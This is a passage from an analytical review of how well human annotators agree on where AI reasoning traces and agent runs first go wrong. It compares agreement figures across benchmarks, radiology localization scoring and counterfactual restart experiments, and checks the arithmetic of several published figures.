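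| Source | What annotators labelled | Reported agreement | Which labels the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | First error | Alpha of 0.979 to 0.998 | Simple tasks that need no expertise |
| Chu and colleagues | Every step | 95.1%, alpha of 0.726 | First-round labels on every response |
| Zhao and colleagues | Every step | Over 95% on error positions | 200 traces on which two AI models had agreed |
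| Sun and colleagues | First error | Three out of three on about 81% of solutions | Apparently after discussion, without discarded solutions |
| Zheng and colleagues | First error | Three out of three on about 66% of solutions | First-round labels, without discarded solutions |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the units differ as well as the material. Most of the variation has fairly ordinary explanations.

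### Easy material

Tyen and colleagues picked tasks in which mistakes were likely to be unambiguous. Four of them were sorting words, keeping track of objects as people swap them, ordering objects from clues, and arithmetic. In most of these, a reader can check a step against the previous one by applying a fixed rule. The annotators had no domain expertise and worked from written guidelines. On a fifth task, matching brackets, the traces varied so little that the researchers labelled most of them with a program.

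The word-sorting traces averaged 11.7 steps, longer than the average in any part of ProcessBench, and alpha was still 0.979, so length alone does not make first errors hard to agree on. Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. Mathematicians often disagreed in ProcessBench, where the steps were much harder to judge, while non-experts agreed almost perfectly on word sorting.

Agreement on correctness falls with difficulty as well. For *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had science and engineering graduate students judge whether AI-written answers to mathematical problems were correct. Kappa was 0.87 on problems derived from GSM8K and 0.76 on the harder ones derived from MATH. Both figures are fairly high, but the researchers had excluded the work of any annotator whose accuracy against the adjudicated labels was below 90%.

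The same annotators had to find the earliest error that invalidated an answer, because that error determined the answer's error type. Kappa on the type fell from 0.91 on the simpler problems to 0.70 on the harder ones for computational errors, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 for logic errors. Liang and colleagues report agreement on the verdict and the type, but not on the location. They also excluded items with several independent errors that annotators could not reliably put in order. These items are presumably among the hardest to label with a single first error.

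### Labels pooled over every step

Chu and colleagues come closest to a reliability study. For each of 2,598 AI responses, two annotators from a group of six labelled the steps independently, and a seventh person settled disagreements. The annotators first judged whether each step followed from the passages and the earlier steps, without seeing the model's final answer or the reference answer. The researchers published the level of agreement from before adjudication and kept the disputed responses.

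The two annotators gave the same label to 95.1% of 12,101 steps. Most of this agreement was on steps that both called sound. Because they called about 90% of steps sound, they would have agreed on 82% by chance, and alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.726. When one annotator marked a step as unsound, the other did so about 75% of the time.

Pooled across responses, 4.9% of these steps were disputed, but each response had 4.7 of them on average, so 595 responses (22.9%) contained at least one disputed step. The share would be larger for longer traces. If each step independently had a 4.9% chance of being disputed, about 63% of 20-step traces would contain at least one disputed step.

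The published figures also allow a rough comparison between judging a whole response and identifying its faulty steps. A response counts as unsound if at least one of its steps is unsound. The annotators agreed on this overall verdict for 89.9% of responses and differed on about 262. The rates imply that both annotators judged about 530 responses unsound.

In each of the 595 responses with a disputed step, one annotator marked a step as unsound and the other did not. If they still agreed on the overall verdict, the second annotator must have marked some other step as unsound. The overall verdicts differed in at most 262 of these responses, so in at least 333, both annotators judged the response unsound but marked different sets of steps. That is more than 60% of the responses they both judged unsound.

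The annotators probably disagreed about the first error less than 60% of the time. They labelled every step, so some of their disputes may concern carried-forward errors, which a first-error rule would avoid. Chu and colleagues don't report agreement on the first error.

The annotators agreed 99.7% of the time on whether the final answer was correct. By then they could see the reference answer, so they only had to decide whether two short answers meant the same thing. Comparing this figure with their agreement on step labels is therefore of little use for measuring how hard it is to judge an argument. They agreed less often on what was wrong with a step, giving the same reason for 82% of the steps that both marked as unsound.

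Chu and colleagues had also removed many ambiguous questions in advance. Two screeners checked whether the passages supported a single answer that matched the reference, and 434 of the 1,300 questions were ultimately excluded. The screeners disagreed on 9% of the questions even in this preliminary check. Annotators would probably have disagreed more when labelling responses to the excluded questions.

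### Traces selected because two models agreed

The figure from Zhao and colleagues depends on stronger selection. Two AI models from different companies labelled the steps of each trace. The researchers sorted the traces by how closely the models agreed, then drew 200 at random from the group with complete agreement. Two people reviewed each of these traces, and they agreed on more than 95% of error positions.

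If two different models give the same label to every step, the trace probably has either obvious errors or none. High human agreement on such traces is therefore expected, and is little evidence of agreement on other traces. Zhao and colleagues used the check to decide whether they could rely on the models' labels when the models agreed, which was a reasonable use. But the level of agreement they found almost certainly overestimates how well people agree on errors in audio reasoning generally.

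Two people labelled each trace on which the models disagreed, and a third settled disputes. A human agreement rate would be most useful for these traces, but the researchers don't give one. They discarded traces on which all three people differed, and removed some of the most disputed traces for poor quality before anyone labelled them.

The reviewers were members of the research team, so they presumably knew the labelling rules well and read them the same way. Zhao and colleagues describe the human work as review and correction, so the reviewers may also have seen the models' labels, which would have made their own labels more alike. Even under these favorable conditions, agreement on the type of error was lower, at just over 85%.

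### Agreement after discussion

Sun and colleagues had three annotators look for the first error in each solution. The annotators of the scientific problems had bachelor's degrees in the relevant subject. A company recruited people with bachelor's degrees for the logic problems. Each annotator also wrote down what was wrong with the step, which mattered when the three did not all agree.

When the three annotators disagreed, each saw the conflicting labels and the reasons for them, and could either accept another label or argue against it. If they still disagreed, they read each other's arguments and had another chance to change their labels. The researchers kept the solution if at least two of the three finally agreed on a label. They discarded about 15% of solutions, half the rate in ProcessBench. This lower rate doesn't show that the annotators agreed more to begin with, because ProcessBench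 required three matching labels without discussion, which is a much harder standard to meet.

All three annotators agreed on 72.0% to 92.1% of the retained solutions, depending on the subject. The paper gives an overall figure of 76.4%, but the weighted average of the figures for the nine subjects is about 81%, so these figures can't all be right. Sun and colleagues credit the discussion procedure for the high consensus, which suggests that they counted agreement after the discussions.

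As in ProcessBench, annotators agreed less when a solution contained an error, even after two rounds of discussion. In physics, they were unanimous on 79.9% of solutions with an error and 93.4% of those without. For abductive reasoning (inferring the cause of an observation), the figures were 71.0% and 91.1%.

Discussion may well improve the labels, which is a good reason to use it when building a dataset. An annotator who overlooked an error can recognize it once someone points it out. But an annotator may also give in to a confident colleague, or simply want to finish. A count of agreement taken after discussion cannot separate corrected oversights from mistaken concessions, or either from independent agreement. The first-round labels would show how often people agreed on their own, but Sun and colleagues do not report them separately.

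### Agreement after review

Pandit and colleagues put far more work into annotating each solution in their Hard2Verify benchmark. They used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each of the 200 solutions went through one round of annotation and three rounds of review. The initial grading took an average of 90 minutes per solution, or nearly ten minutes for each of its roughly nine steps. The longest response took up to four hours. In the pilot study of Sun and colleagues, annotators took about ten minutes for a whole solution, which had almost 14 steps on average.

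The three reviews were probably much lighter than the first annotation. Grading averaged 90 minutes per solution and review averaged 63, which comes to 510 hours for 200 solutions and fits the total of "over 500 hours" that Pandit and colleagues report. This suggests that the 63 minutes covers all three reviews, or about 21 minutes each. That is enough time to check someone else's labels, but hardly enough to grade an olympiad proof from scratch at the first annotator's pace.

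Pandit and colleagues describe the reviews both as "independent agreement checks" and as a way to resolve disagreements. In describing the annotation, they don't report how often a reviewer disagreed with the original label or how often a label changed. The time spent on the labels is some reason to think they are very accurate. But a reviewer who starts from an existing label is not independent, and may accept a doubtful step that they would have marked on a fresh reading. The annotators could also consult language models, so more than one of them could have received the same bad suggestion.

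A second group of experts could still measure agreement by grading the same 200 solutions without seeing the existing labels. At 90 minutes per solution, this would take about 300 hours.

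## Studies that ask the same experts for both the verdict and the location

Agreement figures for correctness and for location often come from different readers and different material, so a gap between them may have little to do with how the two tasks differ. A few researchers have asked the same readers to judge whether a trace is correct and to locate its first error. Yeadon and colleagues did this for physics, first in a small pilot and then on a larger set of solutions.

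### Six annotators and 18 physics solutions

The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection hard enough that leading AI models still got many answers wrong. Yeadon and colleagues removed questions with images, questions without a single exact answer and questions that mainly tested recall. That left 99, and nine of these went into the pilot. Three AI models each solved every question in numbered steps. Any errors in the solutions were the models' own, not inserted by the researchers.

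The lead author labelled nine of the 27 pilot solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then read the other 18 independently. Any two of them agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right, and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They named the same step only 43.4% of the time, and came within one step of each other 64.3% of the time.

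Yeadon and colleagues don't say which pairs the last two figures cover. Six annotators make 15 pairs, so 18 solutions give 270 comparisons if every annotator labelled every solution. The first two figures match 251 and 232 of these comparisons, but no whole number out of 270 gives 43.4%. The step figures therefore probably come from a smaller set, presumably the comparisons in which both annotators named a step.

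All six annotators agreed on the answer for 15 of the 18 solutions, so they disagreed about it on only three. One annotator dissenting on each of two solutions and an even split on the third would produce the 19 disagreeing pairs. Disagreement about the step must have been spread across many more solutions.

Comparing step numbers can exaggerate trivial differences, and Yeadon and colleagues note that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error. But only about 37% of the pairs who named different steps were one step apart, so most of the disagreement was about more than which of two adjacent steps to choose.

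The pilot covered only 18 solutions to six questions, so one confusing question could have affected three solutions. The pilot also took place before the researchers had settled how to treat exploratory reasoning, so annotators working under the final rules might have agreed more often.

### Physicists and an AI debate

The main study covered 237 solutions to 79 questions. Physicists with relevant expertise labelled 174 of them. Separately, two AI models debated all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label for each solution, GPT-5.5 argued against it, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled each solution on its own, and Claude read all of this before giving a final verdict. The lead author then settled the disagreements between physicists and AI without seeing which side had proposed which label.

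| Question | Pilot, two annotators | Main study, physicist and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% |

Only the pilot compares human readers with one another. The right-hand column does not measure agreement between experts, because hardly any solution had a second human reader. The physicists returned 204 annotations on 198 solutions, including some that the researchers later excluded.

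The 51.4% covers solutions in which both the physicist and the AI debate named a step. Yeadon and colleagues don't say how many there were, but they mention 19 solutions on which both sides and the final label matched, and 19 out of 37 is 51.4%. If the denominator is 37, the sample is so small that a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 67% would be consistent with the result.

The 51.4% also leaves out solutions in which only one side found an error. If the 79.3% covers all 174 solutions, there were 36 of these, almost as many as the 37 in which both sides found one. So at least one side found an error in about 73 solutions, and both named the same step in only about 19 of those, or 26%.

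### Correcting the three figures for chance

Correcting the 51.4% agreement on the step for the researchers' chance rate of 15.1% gives (0.514 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151), or about 0.43. The median length was 12.5 steps for solutions with a wrong answer and 10 steps for those with a right answer but a false step, which would suggest a chance rate nearer 10%. That rate gives 0.46, so the result does not depend much on the chance rate.

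The other two figures also need correcting for chance agreement. About 65% of the final answers were right, so two readers who each called 65% of them right at random would agree 54.5% of the time. The 95.6% agreement on final answers therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.90. Kappa for whether a solution contains an error depends on how many solutions each side marked as faulty, which the researchers don't report. Plausible values put it between 0.5 and 0.6.

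After correction for chance, agreement falls from about 0.90 on the answer to between 0.5 and 0.6 on whether the reasoning contains an error, and then to 0.43 on the step. Most of the drop therefore comes before readers have to name a step, although in the raw figures the largest drop comes when they name one. The pilot is less clear. If its chance rate was also 15.1%, its corrected agreement on the step was 0.33, and kappa on the presence of an error could have been as high as 0.72.

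Chu and colleagues have far more data, and their results support the main study's pattern, in which the large drop in agreement is between judging an answer and judging an argument. Their annotators reached an alpha of 0.990 on whether the final answer was correct. Alpha was between 0.739 and 0.797 on three yes-or-no questions about each trace as a whole: whether it pursued what the question asked, whether it established the answer the model submitted, and whether it established the reference answer. For individual steps, alpha was only slightly lower, at 0.726. The traces were short and factual, so these figures might not carry over to physics.

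### Why the answer is easy to agree on

Judging a final answer required little knowledge of physics. Yeadon and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference to the precision the problem warranted, and they accepted algebraically equivalent forms. An annotator might have had to decide whether 0.18 matches 0.175, but most comparisons would have been easier.

High agreement reached in this way is only as reliable as the reference. Sixteen of the 99 references were faulty, and the researchers used corrected ones for 14 of the 79 questions they kept. Other questions had no single right answer. The answer to one about metal fatigue depended on the maximum number of load cycles. The reference assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that chose it would be marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

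Comparing answers also usually gives the right verdict on the reasoning. In the final labels, all 83 solutions with a wrong answer contained an error, and 130 of the 154 with a right answer did not. A reader who only compared answers would judge 213 of the 237 solutions correctly, but would miss the error in the other 24 and could not locate any of the errors.

One of those 24 answered a question about how many values in a certain physical spectrum lie below 14. The model argued that the nonzero values come in identical pairs. The two values it treated as identical are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so its count was right. Another answered a question about whether adding a mute to a violin raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude, a different quantity, goes down, and answered "down". The frequency also goes down, because the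 mute adds mass.

A reader can find errors like these only by following the argument, and the labels for these solutions were much more contentious than the rest. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 (67%), compared with 26 of the other 213 (12%), so the physics labels for these solutions rest largely on one person's decisions. Right answers with a faulty step were far more common in the hardest part of ProcessBench, so disagreement over labels may be a bigger problem elsewhere.

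### Grading research-level proofs

Mathematicians grading AI proofs show a similar pattern. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level problems collected from working mathematicians. Each problem's author grades the AI solutions to it, giving 0 to 3 points for overall progress and answering eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the end result is correct and whether the solution contains incorrect logic. To test the grading, several people independently graded solutions to 43 of the problems, which gave 144 paired judgments.

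| What graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% |
| Hallucinated facts | 74.4% |
| Conceptual error | 74.0% |
| Calculation error | 70.4% |
| Incorrect logic | 66.7% |
| Exact progress score, 0 to 3 | 56.2% |
| Progress score within one point | 89.6% |

The graders did not name a step, so the study doesn't measure agreement on location. It shows that agreement can be low even when graders don't have to locate the error. If two graders report incorrect logic at the same rate, they will agree at least 50% of the time by chance, so 66.7% agreement corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.33. The same calculation for the end result gives a kappa of at most 0.87.

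Some of the low agreement on errors may arise because graders give the same fault different names. One grader may call it incorrect logic while another calls it a conceptual error. Schmitt and colleagues let each grader keep private notes on such decisions, which helps a grader stay consistent but doesn't make two graders consistent with each other.

The researchers describe agreement on the progress score as high, at about 90%, but that figure counts scores within one point of each other as agreement. Two graders choosing at random from four scores would come that close 62.5% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement is 0.72 within one point and 0.42 for an exact match. The researchers also report that agreement was high on 50.0% of the questions, moderate on 44.4% and low on 5.6%. These percentages fit 18 or 36 questions but not 43, so the breakdown apparently omits some questions.

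Schmitt and colleagues found that, in some disagreements, the second grader had marked a solution wrong because they did not know that a theorem the model cited exists and applies. The problem's author is usually more expert in that area, so the researchers expect fewer such errors in the official grades. This is reasonable, but it means the test partly measures differences in knowledge between graders. The disagreements also show that an expert in mathematics can lack the knowledge to check a particular step.

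### How readers reach a verdict or a location

A sample problem in *IMProofBench* asks for a formula that counts stable graphs with three edges. Stable graphs are labelled networks that appear in algebraic geometry, and the count depends on a whole number g. The model Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated counts of 2, 9 and 21 for g = 2, 3 and 4. It then based its answer on the claim that these values implied a quadratic formula, but the correct formula has a cubic term.

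A grader can reject this answer in several ways. A grader with the reference solution only has to compare its answer, 114, with the 119 that a quadratic through the three values gives for g = 8. A grader without the reference could count the graphs for g = 5 and get 34 instead of 38. Another could read the solution and object to the first line that looked wrong, which might come after the first error. All three would correctly call the answer wrong, but any of them could have missed the unjustified jump to a quadratic.

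To name the first error, a reader has to check and accept every step before it. A reader who finds a real error will still give the wrong location if they missed an earlier one. Suppose a trace contains three separate errors, and two readers each have a 60% chance of noticing each one, independently, and never object to a sound step. Each reader finds at least one error 94% of the time, and the two agree on whether the trace is faulty 88% of the time. But when both find an error, they name the same step only 49% of the time. The example is invented, but its 88% and 49% are close to the 86% and 43% in the physics pilot, so oversights alone could produce a gap of that size.

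Mistaken objections have a similar effect. Suppose the only error is in step 10, and a reader wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps. The chance that the reader accepts all of the first nine steps is 0.97⁹, or about 76%. In the other 24% of cases, the reader correctly says that the trace contains an error, but bases this on an objection to a sound step.

This also explains how two graders can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the mathematics. One grader may reject a proof because it cites a theorem they have never heard of, while another who knows the theorem reads on and finds a real mistake two pages later. Both reject the proof, so their verdicts match. Without the later mistake, the same difference in knowledge would produce opposite verdicts.

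The gap should be smaller when a trace contains just one error. Schmitt and colleagues observed that model solutions often go wrong in a single place, with one false claim or simplifying assumption worded confidently, for example as a "well-known result". Readers who find such a claim will mostly agree on where it is, so readers will disagree mainly about whether the solution contains an error at all. Whether experts disagree more about detection or location therefore depends partly on the material, and each of these studies covers only one field.

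### Scoring detection and location together

Radiologists looking for a lesion in a scan can also correctly report that one is present while pointing at healthy tissue. Researchers usually measure their performance with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Radiologists rate their confidence that each image contains a lesion, and the researchers plot the share of lesion images reported as positive against the share of clean images reported as positive at every confidence threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. A radiologist who points to the wrong place on a lesion image still gets full credit.

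Starr, Metz and colleagues (1975), in *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, studied a scoring rule that counts a detection only when the reader also identifies the correct location. They developed a model that predicts this stricter score from the ordinary ROC curve, and confirmed it experimentally. A plot of the stricter score against the false-positive rate is now called a localization ROC curve.

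Swensson and Judy (1981), in *Detection of noisy visual targets*, extended the idea to different numbers of possible locations. In their model, an observer assesses every location and reports a target if the most suspicious one exceeds a threshold. Let a be the chance that an empty location exceeds the threshold, and b the chance that the target's location does not. With m locations, the chance of correctly reporting no target in a clean image is (1 − a)^m, and the chance of missing a target is b(1 − a)^(m − 1). If a is 0.05, b is 0.4 and there are eight locations, the observer reports a target in 72% of the images that contain one. But the target's location exceeds the threshold in only 60% of them, so at least 12 of the 72 percentage points come from false alarms elsewhere in the image.

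In a test of the model, five observers looked for a faint disc in simulated scans. They chose the right position 89.5% of the time when there were two possible positions, 75.3% with four and 52.6% with eight. Chance would give 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.79, 0.67 and 0.46, so observers still did worse with more positions. They had no time limit, but each extra position was another place where random noise could look like a disc. A longer trace may likewise contain more sound steps that look wrong to a reader, and correcting for a chance rate of 1/n would not remove that effect.

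In *Unified measurement of observer performance in detecting and localizing target objects*, Swensson (1996) later gave a method for fitting both curves at once and illustrated it with radiologists searching chest films for nodules. The method assumes that a target doesn't make other parts of the image look more or less suspicious. That assumption would often fail for reasoning, because a wrong value in step 3 can make steps 4 to 10 look wrong too. Researchers could still use the scoring rule for reasoning traces, but they probably couldn't use detection accuracy to predict location accuracy in the same way.

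*Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* (Bellmann, Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the stricter rule can matter. The researchers printed realistic models of a neck, eight with a faint lesion one centimeter across and one without, so they knew where each lesion was. Thirteen radiologists each read 936 scans, which used three methods of constructing an image from the X-ray data. They rated their confidence that a lesion was present and circled any they saw.

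| Image method | ROC area | Localization ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 0.724 | 0.407 |
| Iterative reconstruction | 0.696 | 0.338 |
| Filtered back projection | 0.671 | 0.313 |

The two columns use different scales. A localization curve ends at the share of lesions the reader locates correctly, not at 1, so the area for guessing is well below 0.5 (about 0.06 with eight equally likely positions). An area of 0.407 therefore does not mean the radiologists did worse than chance. The best and worst methods differed by 0.094 on the localization score, compared with 0.053 on the ordinary one, so requiring a location revealed more of the difference between them.

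For reasoning traces, a researcher could ask readers how confident they are that a trace contains an error and which step contains the first one, then count a faulty trace as detected only if the reader names the right step. Suppose two readers each wrongly flag one in ten clean traces. One flags 90% of the faulty traces but locates the first error in 40%, and the other flags 70% but locates it in 60%. The first reader scores higher if only the verdict counts, but the second scores higher if the step must also be right. Yeadon and colleagues applied a simple version of this rule to AI checkers, counting missed and misplaced errors equally as failures.

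The researcher would need to know the true first error, as Bellmann and colleagues knew where they had put their lesions, and decide how close an answer must be. Bellmann and colleagues required an overlap of at least half, which a circle of the correct size fails if it is more than about 4 millimeters off center. The natural equivalent for a trace is to accept a neighboring step. When Yeadon and colleagues tried this with AI checkers that had no reference answer, the chance-corrected score rose only from 0.199 to 0.201. Near misses by humans may be more informative. If the solutions in the physics pilot had about ten steps each, accepting neighboring steps would raise the annotators' chance-corrected agreement from 0.37 to 0.50.

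## Agreement on where long agent runs go wrong

The mathematics and physics solutions discussed so far mostly had about ten steps. An AI agent that repairs software or organizes a trip makes a plan, calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results and tries again. The log of one failed run can have hundreds of steps.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, an expert named the agent mainly responsible and the step where it made the decisive error, and noted whether they were certain. The experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed these until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run.

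Only one expert labelled each run in the first round, so we can't tell from the dataset how often two experts would have independently chosen the same step. The dataset also leaves out many of the hardest logs. For their most elaborate agent system, the researchers used only 30 tasks from one of their two sources, because the long logs from the other tasks were too complex to annotate.

### 310 pairs of independent labels

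LongRCA Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, does measure independent agreement. It contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Travel planning accounts for 60% of them, and the rest are software repair, terminal tasks, service tasks and web browsing. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science annotated the runs. Each read the task, the log and the automatic evaluator's result, then named the responsible role (such as the planner or the lodging agent) and the step with the earliest decisive error. They also had AI-written summaries of the log, which did not suggest a cause.

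More than one annotator labelled 294 of the runs, which gives 310 pairs of labels. The table shows how far apart the chosen steps were.

| Distance between the two steps | All 310 pairs | 205 pairs naming the same role | 105 pairs naming different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% | 8.3% | 18.1% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |

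The annotators agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and chose steps within five of each other 50.3% of the time. Of the 185 pairs who chose different steps, only 31 were within five steps. So most of the disagreement was about which event caused the failure, not where in the log that event began.

Correcting for chance narrows the gap between agreement on the role and agreement on the step. If annotators picked roles at random, in proportion to how often each role appears in the final labels for each kind of task, they would agree about 30% of the time. Correcting for this puts agreement on the role at about 0.51. Random guesses spread evenly across the steps would agree only about 1% of the time, so corrected agreement on the step stays near 0.40. If each run has one correct step, at most one of two annotators who disagree can be right, so the annotators in these pairs were right at most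 70% of the time on average.

People agree much more easily on whether an agent succeeded than on where it went wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer applications, two annotators gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent.

Reading time may explain some of the disagreement about steps. The LongRCA logs average about 182,000 characters, equivalent to roughly 30,000 words of ordinary English, or about two hours of reading at a normal pace. Annotators typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run, so they must have skimmed or skipped much of it. Two people who skim different parts of a log can easily blame different steps.

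Practice may also affect agreement. In a calibration round on 100 other runs, the same pool of annotators chose the same step in only 24.7% of 296 pairs. Zhang and colleagues then refined how annotators searched the logs and recorded evidence, without changing the definition of the error. Agreement was 40.3% in the main round, though those runs were different and may have been easier.

Two experts settled the disagreements, and the researchers re-examined all 1,200 runs before release and dropped 60. But 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round had only one annotation, so most of the benchmark had no second independent annotation to reveal disagreement.

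### A lodging price misread at step 73

In the travel-planning run described earlier, the user asked for a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. The reference label is step 73, where the lodging agent first reads a nightly price as a two-night total, but later steps are also plausible locations for the failure. At step 83 the lodging agent recommends a property for $317 and calculates that $172 is left, and at step 86 the planner allocates that money to food and activities. A verifier approves the budget.

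The flights cost $596 and two nights actually cost $634, so the trip is over budget at $1,230 before the traveler has eaten anything.

An annotator could argue for a step other than 73. The search result at step 72 lists prices without showing whether they are nightly, and at step 83 the agent commits to the property that exceeds the budget. The verifier also missed a chance to catch the mistake, although the written rules exclude missed checks.

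The automatic evaluator failed this run for violations of common sense and never ran the budget test, so the run might still have failed with the correct lodging price. The error is real and the agents never repaired it, but whether it contributed to the recorded failure is uncertain.

### Why other projects report higher agreement

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators look for the earliest error responsible for the failure in each run. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.91 on 400 customer-service runs and 0.674 on 86 longer coding runs. Fan and colleagues report 89.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.767 on the labels in AgentProcessBench. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels on 1,184 failed runs in a command-line environment.

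| Source | Average steps | Annotators saw a model's labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 8.5 | Yes | 89.1%, over all steps |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 29 | Yes | 91.2% on the exact step |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | 42 | Yes | Kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | 120 | Yes | 66.7% on the exact step |
| Zhang and colleagues | 156 | No | 40.3% on the exact step |

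Agreement mostly falls as the runs get longer, but the longest runs are also the only ones whose annotators saw no suggested labels.

The figure for coding runs leaves out the worst disagreements. Qi and colleagues started with 110 runs and kept the 86 on which at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. This filter alone guarantees agreement of at least 33%, since one of the three pairs must match. In the other 24 runs no pair matched, so agreement over all 110 runs was about 52%. That is still higher than in LongRCA Bench, but the difference is less than half as large as it first appears. (One of the published figures for the 86 runs must also be slightly off, because kappa can't exceed raw agreement and 0.674 is more than 66.7%.)

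Like Chu and colleagues, Fan and colleagues pool agreement over every step, which can hide disagreement about the first error. Under the error-propagation rule, two annotators who put the first error in a ten-step run at steps 3 and 4 could still agree on nine of the ten labels. Nearly half the runs were also successful, and most steps in those were correct. The two measures can differ substantially. The best AI checker matched 81.6% of the step labels but got the first error right in only 65.8% of runs.

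### Suggested labels and anchoring

A model's suggestions can help annotators find evidence in a long log, but they can also anchor annotators, pulling their judgments toward the suggested answer whether or not it is right. Zhao, Li and colleagues gave both annotators of each run a complete draft by Claude Opus 4.6, with supporting evidence.

Qi and colleagues showed their annotators labels from three models and checked how often each model's label matched the final label. The match rates ranged from 53.2% to 76.8% on the customer-service runs and from 31.4% to 55.8% on the coding runs. The researchers conclude that no single model consistently determined the final labels.

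This check rules out annotators copying one model wholesale, but the models' suggestions could still have swayed them. An annotator who always picked the most convincing of three suggestions would produce figures like these. On the coding runs, GPT-5.4 matched 55.8% of the final labels when it proposed labels for the annotators to read, but 10.5% in a separate test. The researchers gave it details of the failed software tests only when it was proposing labels, which probably explains much of the difference. Some of it could still come from annotators adopting the model's suggestions.

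To check this more directly, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 of the runs without seeing any model's labels. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps. The researchers infer that the suggestions mainly made the work easier, and the fairly small drop from 89.1% supports this. But the original labels had been settled by discussion, so the comparison doesn't show how often two unaided annotators would agree. It also covers all steps rather than just the first error.

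Annotators may sometimes reach high agreement without a model's help. In *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate a graphical interface, annotators agreed on the root-cause step 85.8% of the time before adjudication. They confirmed the final symptom first, then traced backward to the earliest step that introduced the problem. This shared procedure may have helped, and a wrong click is also easier to recognize in a screenshot than a bad design decision is in code. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), first-round labels on failures of agent teams had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent.

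### Judging what would have happened

Depending on the project, annotators who label agent runs may look for the first false step, the earliest decisive error, the point of no return, or the first visible sign of failure. They can find the first false step by checking whether each claim is true, but finding any of the other three usually requires judging what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

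Zhang, Yin and colleagues call an error at step t decisive if, with everything before t unchanged, the run would have succeeded had the action at t and every later action been correct. The label is the earliest such step. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because if every later action is correct, fixing almost any mistake leads to success, including one that the agent repaired a moment later. Annotators must therefore also judge how much the mistake contributed to the actual failure. Qi and colleagues explicitly tell their annotators to exclude mistakes that the agent repaired or that never affected the outcome.

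Annotators struggle to agree on the effects of an error. In a pilot study of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues asked three people to mark every local error, then decide whether the agent repaired it, it persisted, or it did no harm. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.538 on whether a step contained an error and 0.378 on what became of the error. The runs averaged 7.6 local errors, so an annotator looking for the decisive one usually had several candidates.

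The point of no return depends on what the agent could still have done. In an example from Zhao, Li and colleagues, an agent has to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository fails silently, and it starts work in the wrong directory. The researchers put the decisive error at step 2, the point of no return at step 6 and the first visible sign at step 23, when an error message shows that the directory is not a repository. But the agent could presumably have noticed the problem at step 10 and moved its files. The researchers say that "unrecoverable" means only that they observed no recovery, but in a failed run that is true from the decisive error onward. Placing the point of no return at step 6 therefore requires a further judgment about what was still possible.

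Signs of failure are visible in the log, but the annotator has to decide which failure each one indicates. An error message may concern a mistake that the agent fixes immediately. A mechanical rule, such as taking the first failed test after the agent edits a file, doesn't require judging what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but it may select an irrelevant message.

### Restarting the agent to test a label

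Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced the counterfactual judgment with an experiment. They restored a coding agent's environment to its state after a given step, let the agent continue many times from there, and recorded how often it succeeded. Write V(t) for the chance of success after step t. The loss at step t is

Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

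and the losses over a failed run add up to V(0), the agent's chance of success at the start. The researchers did this for 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations per run.

A human annotator with a software background looked for the earliest mistake in 30 of these failed runs, mixed with 10 successful ones, without knowing which had failed. The annotator found no mistake in seven of the failed runs and named one step in each of the other 23. Eighteen of those steps came after the largest loss in the agent's chance of success, and ten of the 18 came after a point where the researchers had established that the agent had little chance left. The researchers measured the loss directly at ten of the 23 named steps and found none at five of them.

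This is weak evidence about annotators in general, because it comes from one person who was looking for the first mistake rather than the decisive one. The measurements are also rough, since with 16 continuations on each side of a step, they would miss a true loss of 0.1 about a third of the time. And a serious error can produce almost no measured loss if the agent nearly always makes it from a given position, because the agent's chance of success is already low before the error.

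The method does show that a failure can have more than one cause. The researchers call a run "erosion" if no single step accounts for at least half of the total loss. About two thirds of the labels from four AI judges were on such runs. In those cases, two annotators could name different steps and both be partly right.

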